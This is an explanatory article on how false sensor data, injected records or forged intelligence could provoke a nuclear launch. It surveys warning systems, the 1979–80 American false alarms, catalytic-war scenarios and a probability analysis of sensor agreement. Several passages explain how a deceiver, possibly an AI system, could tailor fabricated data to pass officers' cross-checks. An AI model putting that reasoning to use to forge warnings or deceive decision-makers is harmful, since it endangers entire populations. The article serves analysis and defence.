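# False warning data and fabricated intelligence as a route to nuclear war

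## What would it mean to start a nuclear war with false information?

States guard their nuclear weapons closely, and an outsider who wanted to fire one would have to steal it or forge a valid launch order. Some writers on nuclear security argue that an attacker might instead cause a nuclear state to fire its own weapons, by making its leaders believe that an attack on them is under way or about to begin. The attacker could be another state, a terrorist group or an AI system. *Hacking Nuclear Command and Control*, a paper on cyberterrorism, claims that terrorists with access to a command centre could fake an attack by one nuclear power on another, and might find this easier than building or acquiring a bomb. Andrew Futter, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, quotes a commission of the disarmament group Global Zero that asked whether hackers could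 "spoof early warning networks" into reporting an attack.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that decisions, rather than accidents, cause wars. A false report can therefore start a nuclear war only if someone with the authority to launch believes it and also believes that waiting would be worse than acting. Schelling thought that a war begun in a panic differs from a planned one in the speed of the decision, the information and misinformation at hand, and what the leader expects to happen if he holds back. A deceiver can supply the misinformation, but the haste and the fear of waiting depend much more on how the target has built its forces and on the politics of the moment.

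### From sensor to launch crew

In the United States, the chain begins with the early warning system, which consists of the satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detect missile launches and report them to national leaders. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the hot plume of a rising missile, and ground radars track missiles as they approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate of 250 separate systems in the whole American nuclear command, control and communications network.

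Sensor reports then go to a processing system, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, which merges them so that officers can judge whether an attack is occurring. The rule at this stage, called dual phenomenology, is that two sensor types that use different physics, normally infrared satellites and radar, should both confirm an attack. The officers work at several command posts, the most important of which are NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles and aircraft; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and US Strategic Command, or STRATCOM, which would carry out a launch order.

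If the system identifies an attack or an event that looks abnormal, an emergency conference call links the president to the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority describes the next steps. The military leaders explain the possible attack and the president's options. An aide who stays nearby carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president chooses one of these plans, or asks STRATCOM for an alternative if there is time, and proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. The order goes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and from there to the crews of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. The message that carries it is called the Emergency Action Message (Bruce Blair, *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, 2019).

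The US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. Officers advise him and authenticate the order, and they may raise doubts about its legality, but neither they nor Congress can overrule it. A deceiver therefore has to convince only the president. But the president learns of an attack from officers who have already looked at the evidence, so false information must either get past them or reach him another way.

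### How much time there is

A long-range missile fired from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that. If the president wants to fire back before the attack damages American weapons or the means of commanding them, then detection, assessment, the conference, the decision and the launch must all fit into the flight time. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate this leaves the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Zbigniew Brzezinski, national security adviser to President Carter, used a smaller figure of three to seven minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, also shows how much the warning time depends on the sensor. The radars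 of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning, and the infrared satellites that followed gave between 25 and 30. Against missiles from submarines off the North American coast, a separate radar network of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes in total.

Time pressure is greatest for a leader considering launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. (United States documents often say "launch under attack".) Schelling wrote in 1960, when the sensors were new, that a country that acts quickly risks starting a war over a false alarm, while one that waits risks losing the forces it needs to retaliate. Blair spent much of his career on the danger that a warning failure could trigger a launch of America's land-based Minuteman missiles. The Pentagon classified one of his studies on the subject so highly that the National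 Security Archive (2019) could not find a copy.

No rule obliges a president to fire within those minutes. Bombers can leave their bases early, and missiles on submarines might survive an attack on American territory. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, notes that a president can always wait and gather more information, but that waiting could in some circumstances leave the country in a worse position.

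A deceiver also has little time. If someone fabricates a missile launch from Russia, the absence of explosions will expose the deception within half an hour, so the decision to retaliate has to come before then.

### Where falsehood can enter

Leaders receive two kinds of warning. Tactical warning is notice that missiles are in flight. Strategic warning is notice that an adversary is preparing to attack, and it comes mostly from intelligence. Peter Hayes (2026), who summarised a STRATCOM instruction on missile warning, points out that the command applies "strategic warning" to hostilities that "may be imminent", while analysts usually have a longer period in mind. A deceiver could fake either kind by interfering with the sensor, falsifying the data behind it, or misleading the people who read the result.

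A deceiver can target a sensor by spoofing, which means sending a counterfeit signal that a receiver or sensor accepts as genuine. Natural objects can have a similar effect. In September 1960 Schelling's essay mentioned Soviet hints that seagulls or meteors might look like aircraft or missiles on a radar screen. The following month a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Its operators quickly realized that the report was false. The echoes were real, but the system had not been set up to exclude the moon. A spoofer would have to produce such a signal on purpose and make it resemble missiles closely enough that operators would still believe it after checking.

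Data injection avoids that difficulty by putting false records into a system downstream of its sensors, so that displays show what no sensor detected. This happened by accident in November 1979, when software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD. An intruder who did this deliberately would need to imitate only the format of a launch report, not the physics of a launch. Jon Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, observes that the network joining warning satellites, leaders, commanders and weapons increasingly relies on digital technology, which has made its cybersecurity a pressing concern.

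The last route, fabricated intelligence, is meant to mislead the people who judge another state's intentions, and it leaves the warning system untouched. It consists of forged messages, images, voices, documents or reports. In 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry then declared the story fictitious. The episode ended there, far short of a launch order, but an invented news story had drawn a nuclear threat from a serving minister without its author breaking into any system. An AI adviser could give a deceiver another way to influence judgement. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) points out that such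 a system could sway leaders even with no connection to the launchers.

Forged evidence of preparations for an attack can shape officials' expectations for weeks, whereas a phantom missile is exposed after 30 minutes, when nothing arrives. But officials also have more time to check the forged evidence, and they would have to start a war based on a prediction. The two methods could reinforce each other, because officers who already believed that the other side was about to strike would find a doubtful radar report more credible.

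### Catalytic war

The motive for doing this is not obvious, because a state that tricked its rival into seeing an attack from its own territory would bring the retaliation on itself. An expert interviewed by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, therefore judged that states are much more likely to try to disable an opponent's nuclear systems than to cause a launch. A third party might hope to avoid the retaliation. Strategists use the term catalytic war for a war between two states that a third party deliberately sets off. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction without being used up.

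The idea dates from the Cold War, and by 1962 it was familiar enough to be the subject of a journal article, *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962). The main worry then was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other. Novelists had already written about this. Schelling retells the plot of Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, in which Albania bombs Naples, a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv, Egypt bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia after someone has had only minutes to decide. The third party in these stories needed its own nuclear weapon. That requirement made the idea seem remote, especially if the third party was a terrorist group.

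In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, James Johnson (2021) acknowledges that many considered catalytic war unworkable, but argues that a third party could start one without a nuclear weapon. He says digital deception is becoming a more accessible option than acquiring a nuclear weapon or a "dirty bomb". In a summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he explains that commanders receive more data than they can verify, command systems are becoming more automated, and AI makes convincing forgeries easier to produce. Because cyberattacks are also hard to trace, an attacker could target both states at once and persuade each that the other was responsible, which Johnson calls a "double-sided catalytic attack".

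He illustrates the danger with three fictional scenarios. In the first, an unidentified group manipulates data or spoofs signals in two rival states, and each blames the other until one strikes first. In the second, during a period of tension, a third party floods social media and open-source mapping platforms with fake satellite images of one state's mobile missile launchers on the move. The rival cannot verify the images, its military presses for action, and it attacks, believing it is acting in self-defence. In the third, a state hires hackers to make a deepfake video of a rival's commanders plotting a first strike and leak it into the intended victim's AI-assisted intelligence system.

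These stories show how a deception might be put together, but not how likely it is to succeed, because each assumes the hardest step, which is that a government launches a strike on evidence it could not confirm. Johnson concedes that the ending could differ, for instance if software exposed the forgery or the accused state gave reassurance through a private channel. He also thinks a cyberattack on warning satellites and radars would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, although he expects AI to lower that barrier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's expert considers a launch caused by third-party hackers a real risk, but thinks such groups could more easily start a crisis or make one worse.

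### Two views of the danger

After the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, told the president to expect more of them. But he said the "human safeguards", the people who read the warning data, left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Defenders of the present arrangements similarly argue that a president and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out Russian attack. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they also argue that the president would not have to launch, because the United States has forces that could survive a first strike.

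Critics find the same record less reassuring. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks the alarms could have had a worse outcome if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests, or if serious political tension had made officials more nervous. Blair adds that safeguards such as confirmation of an attack weakened after war plans incorporated launch under attack in the late 1970s.

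The critics' case is even stronger when the false warning is deliberate, because a deceiver can choose the moment and correct the mistakes that exposed accidental false alarms. Marion Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, disbelieved a report of five American missiles in 1983 partly because five seemed too few for a real attack. A forger would know to fake more, but the defenders' best reply is that anyone who fakes hundreds of missiles must also make the satellite and radar data match.

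## How does a warning system tell a real attack from a false one?

Satellite and radar data are hard to forge at the same time because the satellite detects the heat of a burning rocket motor, while the radar detects its own radio pulses reflected off a solid object. Solar glare can cause a false reading on the satellite, and a spent rocket stage falling out of orbit can cause one on the radar. Hardly anything except a rocket in flight produces both signals in the right order and along the same path.

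Dual phenomenology was already an old rule in 1980, when the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate a run of false alerts. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), called the rule "a fundamental and critical design feature" and described how it worked.

### Heat first, then an echo

An American satellite can send an alert within seconds of detecting a missile's plume, according to the Deccan Herald. The system compares the plume's infrared pattern with those of earlier missiles. The plume lasts only while the motor burns, which is a few minutes for a long-range missile. The missile then coasts through space and is much harder for the satellites to detect.

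Radar cannot confirm a launch at once, because radio waves travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the Earth hides the missile. A radar on the ground can detect a missile at a distance of at most √(2Rh + h²), where R is the Earth's radius and h is the missile's height. That is about 1,600 km for a missile at a height of 200 km, and about 3,700 km for one at 1,000 km. A missile fired from the middle of Russia therefore has to climb high and travel far before a radar in Greenland can track it, and a more powerful transmitter would not let the radar track it sooner.

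Hart and Goldwater describe what officers should expect if Soviet submarines and land-based launchers fired together. Satellites would detect both sets of missiles soon after launch. Within minutes PAVE PAWS, the radar system covering the Atlantic and Pacific approaches, would pick up the missiles from submarines. The northern radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would detect those launched from land several minutes later. A radar in North Dakota would track the land-based missiles in the last part of their flight.

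Officers can check satellite and radar warnings against each other. Once a satellite has located a launch, they can work out roughly where and when the missile should rise above a radar's horizon. If the radar doesn't detect it, the first report was probably wrong. A radar track with no earlier heat signal is also suspicious. Accidental faults seldom pass this test, because both sensors would have to malfunction at matching times and show the same missile path.

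Even then the sensors have confirmed only that a rocket is flying, and it might be a test or a satellite launch. The 2011 STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analysed, which may no longer be in force, therefore separates detection from "discrimination". Operators first pick an event out of background noise such as the aurora, then use its location and direction to judge whether it threatens the United States or its allies. They notify the command posts only after making that judgment.

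A more sensitive detector misses fewer launches but produces more false reports. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem", and according to the 2011 instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never eliminate them. For short-range missiles in a regional conflict, where troops may have only minutes to take cover, US commanders accept more false reports in return for speed. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires "unambiguous" warning. Hayes doubts that anyone can meet this standard, since real information is usually degraded, and he calls the assumption that they can "often misleading if not delusional".

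In peacetime, an operator of the regional system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis, the site commander may waive the second action.

### Who looks at the evidence

In 1980 four command posts judged American warning data: NORAD, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, its alternate in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and PAVE PAWS sent their data directly to all four. NORAD also analysed the data on submarine-launched missiles and sent its results to the other three. Duty officers there had a separate display for each source, so they could check NORAD's results against the data direct from the sensors if NORAD's computers went wrong.

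That protection was incomplete because all the other sensors, including the northern radars that would confirm an attack by land-based missiles, sent their data only to NORAD. An officer at the Pentagon could see the satellite data directly but had to get the northern radar data from NORAD. The designers had put the direct feeds where time was shortest, because missiles from submarines could destroy command posts and ground sensors early in a war.

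When the data suggested a threat or were ambiguous, the duty officers opened a missile display conference. They did this more than 1,600 times in 1979, mostly for routine reasons. The conference ended when the NORAD commander judged whether the evidence pointed to a threat. If he thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could also direct first steps to protect American forces. The next level was the missile attack conference, which would include the president. Nobody had ever convened one by October 1980. Hayes found the newer names "National Event" conference and "National Threat" conference in the 2011 instruction.

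These calls allow time for physical evidence to arrive. While the duty officers compare displays, a land-based missile either comes within radar range or fails to appear. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast leaves much less time for this.

Hart and Goldwater also wanted to keep the officers who decide whether an attack is happening separate from those who would respond to it. The people they consulted agreed that the two jobs require different kinds of judgement and that both would be done under extreme pressure. Under the 2011 instruction, the NORAD commander still assesses attacks on North America, and STRATCOM would carry out the response. STRATCOM assesses missile attacks only if the responsible command cannot.

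### The American system in 2026

In *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, Albon (2026) reported on 1 October that the Space Force had retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, the infrared warning system of the Cold War. The main system is now the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which had six satellites in orbit when Breaking Defense (2025) described plans to replace it. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, those six are in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, and the system also includes two infrared sensors aboard classified satellites on long elliptical orbits over the polar regions.

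The replacement programme, Next-Gen OPIR ("overhead persistent infrared"), will have four satellites, two geosynchronous and two polar. In January 2026 Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's satellites, declared the first one complete and available for launch. The rocket has since caused delays. The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX* (2026) reports that the Vulcan rocket has been grounded since a booster failure in February, and that in October officials moved a next-generation warning satellite to a SpaceX Falcon Heavy. The first polar satellite should follow in 2028, according to ExecutiveBiz's *BAE Systems Completes Payload Component Delivery for Space Force NGP Program*.

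The Space Force also wants many more satellites in lower orbits. Reports disagree on the progress of its medium-orbit layer. ExecutiveGov's *SSC Completes CDR for Epoch 2 Missile Warning Satellites* counts 12 satellites in orbit, while MeriTalk reports that the first launch has slipped from late 2026 to spring 2027. A larger fleet would be harder to destroy and would view each launch from more angles. STRATCOM already valued such "stereo" coverage in its instruction, because two infrared sensors watching the same plume from different directions help to locate and identify the missile. Stereo coverage can also expose a fault or misleading light that affects only one satellite. But a second infrared satellite still measures heat, so it cannot replace the radar.

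The 2011 instruction lists warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, besides the one in North Dakota. Several are old; CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* dates the PAVE PAWS network to the late 1970s and early 1980s and says later upgrades let it track missiles for missile defence as well. STRATCOM rated a type of sensor "green" if it covered at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat might come. The absence of a radar track is therefore evidence against an attack only if the missile should have entered a working radar's coverage.

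Other space sensors detect nuclear explosions. A president who waits until the warheads are due to land could use them to check whether the predicted explosions have occurred, but they cannot help one who wants to fire before the first warhead lands.

### Russia's two layers

Soviet designers reached the same principle later. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), the first Soviet warning radars probably served mainly to alert Moscow's missile defences. A plan for an integrated system appeared only in 1972. It combined infrared satellites with ground radars as a second layer "based on physical principles different from those deployed on satellites". The plan also included radars that bounced signals off the upper atmosphere to detect launches beyond the horizon, but these disappointed their builders and never played a significant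 part.

The Soviet system had a narrower purpose than the American one. Podvig concludes that its builders needed it to detect an attack massive enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate, and that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia could ever count on detecting every isolated launch. Russian officers therefore could not safely dismiss a report of one or two missiles just because another sensor had failed to confirm it.

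Russia has rebuilt much of the warning network that decayed after 1991. At the end of 2014 it had only three old satellites. One was faulty and the other two gave a few hours of coverage a day, so Russia relied on radar alone for much of the time. The online inventory *Early warning* lists six new-generation satellites launched since 2015, four of which may have been working in January 2026. Four are probably enough to watch all potential launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten. The inventory also lists working radars at ten sites in Russia and one in Belarus, and another radar under construction in the far north.

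The Russian system also gives its operators a smaller role. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, explains that it raises the threat level automatically. An operator reports over a separate channel that an automatic warning has gone out, and can argue that his superiors should block it as an error. Designers planned a visual channel that would let operators evaluate the missile situation themselves, but later removed it, reasoning that highly qualified specialists write and test the algorithm in advance, while the operator has less training and may be in an emotional state.

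Their argument has some force against ordinary faults, which engineers can study and correct, but it is weaker against deliberate deception. Russian programmers studied and corrected interference from the sun, which had troubled their radar software for some time. But Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet air force, accepts that nobody can foresee every natural event or "provocative" action and write it into the algorithm. An intruder who understood the algorithm's rules could tailor false data to satisfy them, and might then have only the operator's objection to overcome.

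### China and the states with thin warning

Ryabikhin wrote in 2019 that only Russia and the United States had full-scale warning systems and that the other nuclear states were still developing theirs. Of those states, China has gone furthest, with infrared warning satellites and large ground radars. In October 2019 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system. As the system grows, China will be able to compare heat and radar data as Russia and the United States do. Its leaders will also be able to act on a warning, which creates the risk that they will respond to a false one.

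India, Pakistan and North Korea have much less warning equipment. No public evidence shows that any of them operates infrared warning satellites, and India's long-range tracking radars grew out of its missile defence programme. A state without such satellites can compare one radar with another, but it cannot check whether a radar detection matches the heat from a missile's engine. Missiles between India and Pakistan could arrive within minutes, which leaves little time for any check. Having limited warning equipment offers some protection against false reports of missiles, because a government that expects no reliable radar warning is less likely to build its plans around one. Someone trying to deceive such a government would probably do better to forge evidence of what the other side intends.

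### How much two alarms prove

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows why a second kind of sensor matters so much. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if there is an attack ÷ chance of this evidence if there is none)

The following numbers are illustrative, since the real ones are secret or unknown. Suppose that each sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a false alarm in any ten-minute period, or about five false alarms a year. Suppose also that during a severe crisis the chance that an attack begins in a given ten minutes is 1 in 10,000, or roughly 1.4 per cent a day.

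A satellite alarm is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,900 times more likely during an attack than without one. If the odds of an attack were 1 to 9,999 before the alarm, they are about 0.99 to 1 after it, a probability of about 50 per cent. If the radar then detects nothing, the odds shrink by a factor of about 100, because a working radar would miss only 1 per cent of real attacks. If the radar instead raises an alarm too, the odds grow by another factor of 9,900.

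| Situation | Chance of attack beforehand | Evidence | Chance of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 1 in 10,000 | One alarm | About 50% |
| Crisis | 1 in 10,000 | One alarm, radar silent | About 1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 10,000 | Two independent alarms | 99.99% |
| Calm | 1 in 100 million | One alarm | About 0.01% |
| Calm | 1 in 100 million | Two independent alarms | About 50% |

The lack of a radar detection is evidence against an attack only once the missile should have come into range. Until then, officers in the crisis case have a satellite alarm and even odds of a nuclear attack, and they can only wait to find out whether the attack is real.

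The calm case shows how much the result depends on what people believed beforehand. With these figures, two sensors would give false alarms in the same ten minutes about once in 1,900 years. An attack without a preceding crisis is about as rare, so even two alarms don't settle whether an attack is real. An officer who doubts his instruments because war makes no political sense is reasoning soundly, and the same reasoning makes him more willing to believe them during a crisis.

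### When one intruder controls both alarms

Multiplying the odds by 9,900 a second time is valid only if the sensors fail independently. In a common-cause error, one fault or intruder corrupts several channels at once, so their agreement is not evidence of an attack. A few natural events could cause such an error. The sun, for example, can dazzle an infrared sensor and also disturb a radar, although it is very unlikely to make both show the same missiles on the same course.

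Shared equipment is a bigger concern. Satellites and radars may use different physics, but their reports pass through the same computers, communication lines and displays. In June 1980 one faulty chip at NORAD sent false missile counts to several command posts. The direct feeds from the sensors showed no missiles, which helped expose the error. Hayes points out that the same infrared satellites and ground stations now serve both the strategic and regional warning systems, so a technical fault or a cyberattack could affect both at once. In Russia, satellite data pass through two regional centres to a single command centre at Solnechnogorsk, near Moscow.

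Engineers sometimes guard against false agreement between reports. The American system sends each sensor report along several routes to improve the chance that it arrives, then deletes the extra copies so that the computers do not process one report twice. This works when the duplicates come from a known source, but it would not catch an intruder who invented a satellite report and a matching radar report.

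To see what such an intruder does to the arithmetic, take the crisis case again and add a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone controls both feeds and makes each of them show an attack. Two alarms now have three possible explanations:

- a real attack that both sensors detect: 0.0001 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.000098
- an intruder who shows an attack on both: 0.0001 × 1, or 0.0001
- two accidental false alarms: 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 0.00000001

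Coincidence is now a very unlikely explanation for the warning, while a real attack and an intrusion are almost equally likely. The probability of a real attack falls from 99.99 per cent to about 50 per cent. Adding more sensors within the intruder's reach barely changes this, because the intruder can make them agree too. However many channels report missiles, the odds of a real attack cannot exceed the prior probability of an attack divided by that of such an intrusion.

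Defenders and critics of the present arrangements disagree mainly about that ratio. If the chance of such an intrusion is only 1 in a million, two alarms in the crisis still mean that an attack is about 99 per cent likely. In calm times, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 million, even a remote possibility of intrusion would be a likelier explanation for the alarms, so a deceiver has good reason to wait for a crisis.

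Agreement between sensors is strong evidence against an accidental false alarm, because a stray reflection is unlikely to be followed ten minutes later by an echo at the right height. But a deceiver can calculate that echo using the same physics the officers use to check it, and false data become more convincing the more closely they fit the expected sequence.

An additional sensor that the intruder cannot reach would restore most of the lost confidence. In the example, a third alarm from such a sensor brings the probability of a real attack back to 99.99 per cent. If the sensor raises no alarm, the probability falls to about 1 per cent. A telephone call to a radar site could also provide an independent check, without a new satellite. The 2011 instruction provides for sensor crews to pass their data by voice if the computers or data lines fail, and a call could expose records that someone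 had inserted further along the line. It would help only if the crew were looking at data from before the point of intrusion and the officers thought to call in time.

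## Why did the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 go no further?

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack that no satellite or radar had detected. The episode was an accidental data injection, and it is a rare test of whether officers can recognise an attack that exists only in the data.

Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the 1979 false alarm to President Carter in a secret memo, collected with two covering notes in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack on their screens was a test simulation, so they began the alerting procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon's duty director called a threat assessment conference.

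Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), who could compare their direct feeds, noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's officers began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. Their display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way. The radars and warning satellites were working normally, but the radars had picked up none of the missiles and the satellites had detected no matching launches. The conference judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

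The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different timings, with false data lasting three minutes and NORAD taking eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. A headline on a 2020 National Security Archive posting also gives eight minutes, and a count of 1,400 missiles, but states that NORAD concluded an attack "was underway". That contradicts both other accounts and may be a slip.

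### The tape that nobody loaded

Newspapers reported, based on Pentagon briefings, that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake. The story persists in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* has a version with a test disk instead. The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion and says the simulation was software running in a test of NORAD's new 427M computers. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was supposed to run on an off-line backup system.

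NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced, and in March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Retraining could address a technician's mistake, such as picking up the wrong tape, but engineers could not be sure of fixing a fault they had never found. Before the alarm, NORAD officials had asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds.

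Brown told Carter that a new rule had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. Nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that four months later, test data entered the live system as real on two successive days. On 5 March, the computer at a new radar site on the West Coast treated a simulated target as a real one. On 6 March, a switch in the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia caused the station to send out test data as genuine. Brown's rule had not kept stray test data out, but it had made the data easier to recognise, and officers recognised both mistakes quickly. A general was monitoring each test, and the organisers had given all participants 72 hours' notice of the second.

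### Did nuclear forces go on alert in November?

Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that commanders did not order a higher alert for any nuclear force. But Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces "went on full alert". According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes.

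These accounts cannot all be right. Brown wrote in secret and within two weeks of the event, so he had no need to calm the public, although he did have a reason to defend his department. Bomber crews certainly started their engines in June 1980, and *The New York Times* reported that missile crews also went to a higher state of alert that month. Later writers may have mistakenly attached those details to the November 1979 alarm. That is only a guess, and NORAD's report on the November alarm was still secret in 2012. On the present evidence, Brown's account is the better one.

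### A falling rocket and a Soviet exercise

Two other alarms came from real objects. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. One of three West Coast radars had indicated that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

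The Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a more serious call, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered it but held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar, at Mount Hebo in Oregon, had picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. NORAD's confidence had been of limited use, because equipment that works perfectly can still track a harmless object. A few weeks earlier, the North Dakota radar had also reported a track with high confidence, and the track was accurate, but the object was falling space debris. Odom noted that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but that the data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision.

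The alarm on the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, involved real missiles, which Soviet forces launched from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Early tracking gives only a "fan" of places where a missile might land, and according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. (Odom counted two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater counted four.) Confirming the launch with more sensors would not have settled this alarm, because the launch was real and the officers needed to know where the missiles were going.

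### The circuit that wrote 2s

The alarms of May and June 1980 began in a communications multiplexer. After NORAD's computers analysed the sensor data, the multiplexer put the results into messages for the other command posts. It sent messages constantly, even when nothing was happening, so the other posts could check their lines worked. These filler messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A faulty integrated circuit changed some of the zeros to 2s at random.

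The fault first appeared on 28 May. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that SAC's display had shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody acted on the display, but NORAD began to investigate.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. The number soon jumped to 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where the display showed nothing because NORAD's screens received their data by a different route. NORAD also had no way to see what it was sending to other command posts. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and six minutes after that the Pentagon's showed 200 missiles from submarines. The Pentagon then received a report of 220 land-based missiles, all of which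 had supposedly already landed.

Air Force personnel told Senators Hart and Goldwater why they had disbelieved the 1980 warnings within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the missile counts did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different counts. Of these signs, only the missing sensor data would have exposed the November 1979 simulation as quickly, because it looked like an organised attack. A forger could avoid the other two signs by writing a plausible attack and sending every post the same version.

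Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper, lists two steps that NORAD took after 3 June. It installed software to catch a repeat of the error, and it returned its computers to that night's configuration, hoping the fault would recur so that engineers could find it. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, but the new software failed to identify it immediately. Because the lines to SAC had stayed live during the search, SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and its crews started their engines again. NORAD switched to a backup computer that bypassed the multiplexer only after this alarm.

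The permanent fixes addressed the design as well as the circuit. Filler messages got their own format, so that a damaged one would no longer look like an attack. NORAD added error-checking codes and a screen that showed what it was transmitting. Investigators blamed the circuit, which cost 46 cents, but Brown reported in July that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

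### Brzezinski's 3 a.m. call

The best-known story from these months may be misdated. Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, published it in 1996, and the National Security Archive quotes it. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter, and told Odom to make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back and said there were 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time and said the other warning systems had reported no launches.

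Sources disagree about the date of the call to Brzezinski. Gates blamed the alarm on exercise tapes, which suggests November 1979, and the Archive accepted that date in 2012. According to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*, Brzezinski himself gave the date as 19 November 1979, ten days after the known alarm. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980.

The records that the Archive released in 2020 make November a less likely date for the call to Brzezinski. The November screens showed 1,400 missiles, not 2,200. The June alarm began at about the right hour, and the faulty circuit could have produced the figure 2,200, which consists entirely of 2s and zeros. Odom also wrote of the June conference, "I monitored the call last night – eerie." However, the figure of 250 and the tapes do not fit June, and a fact sheet on the June alarm that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded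 to Brown, after Carter had read it, does not mention a call to Brzezinski. June looks more likely, though Brzezinski may have combined memories of more than one night.

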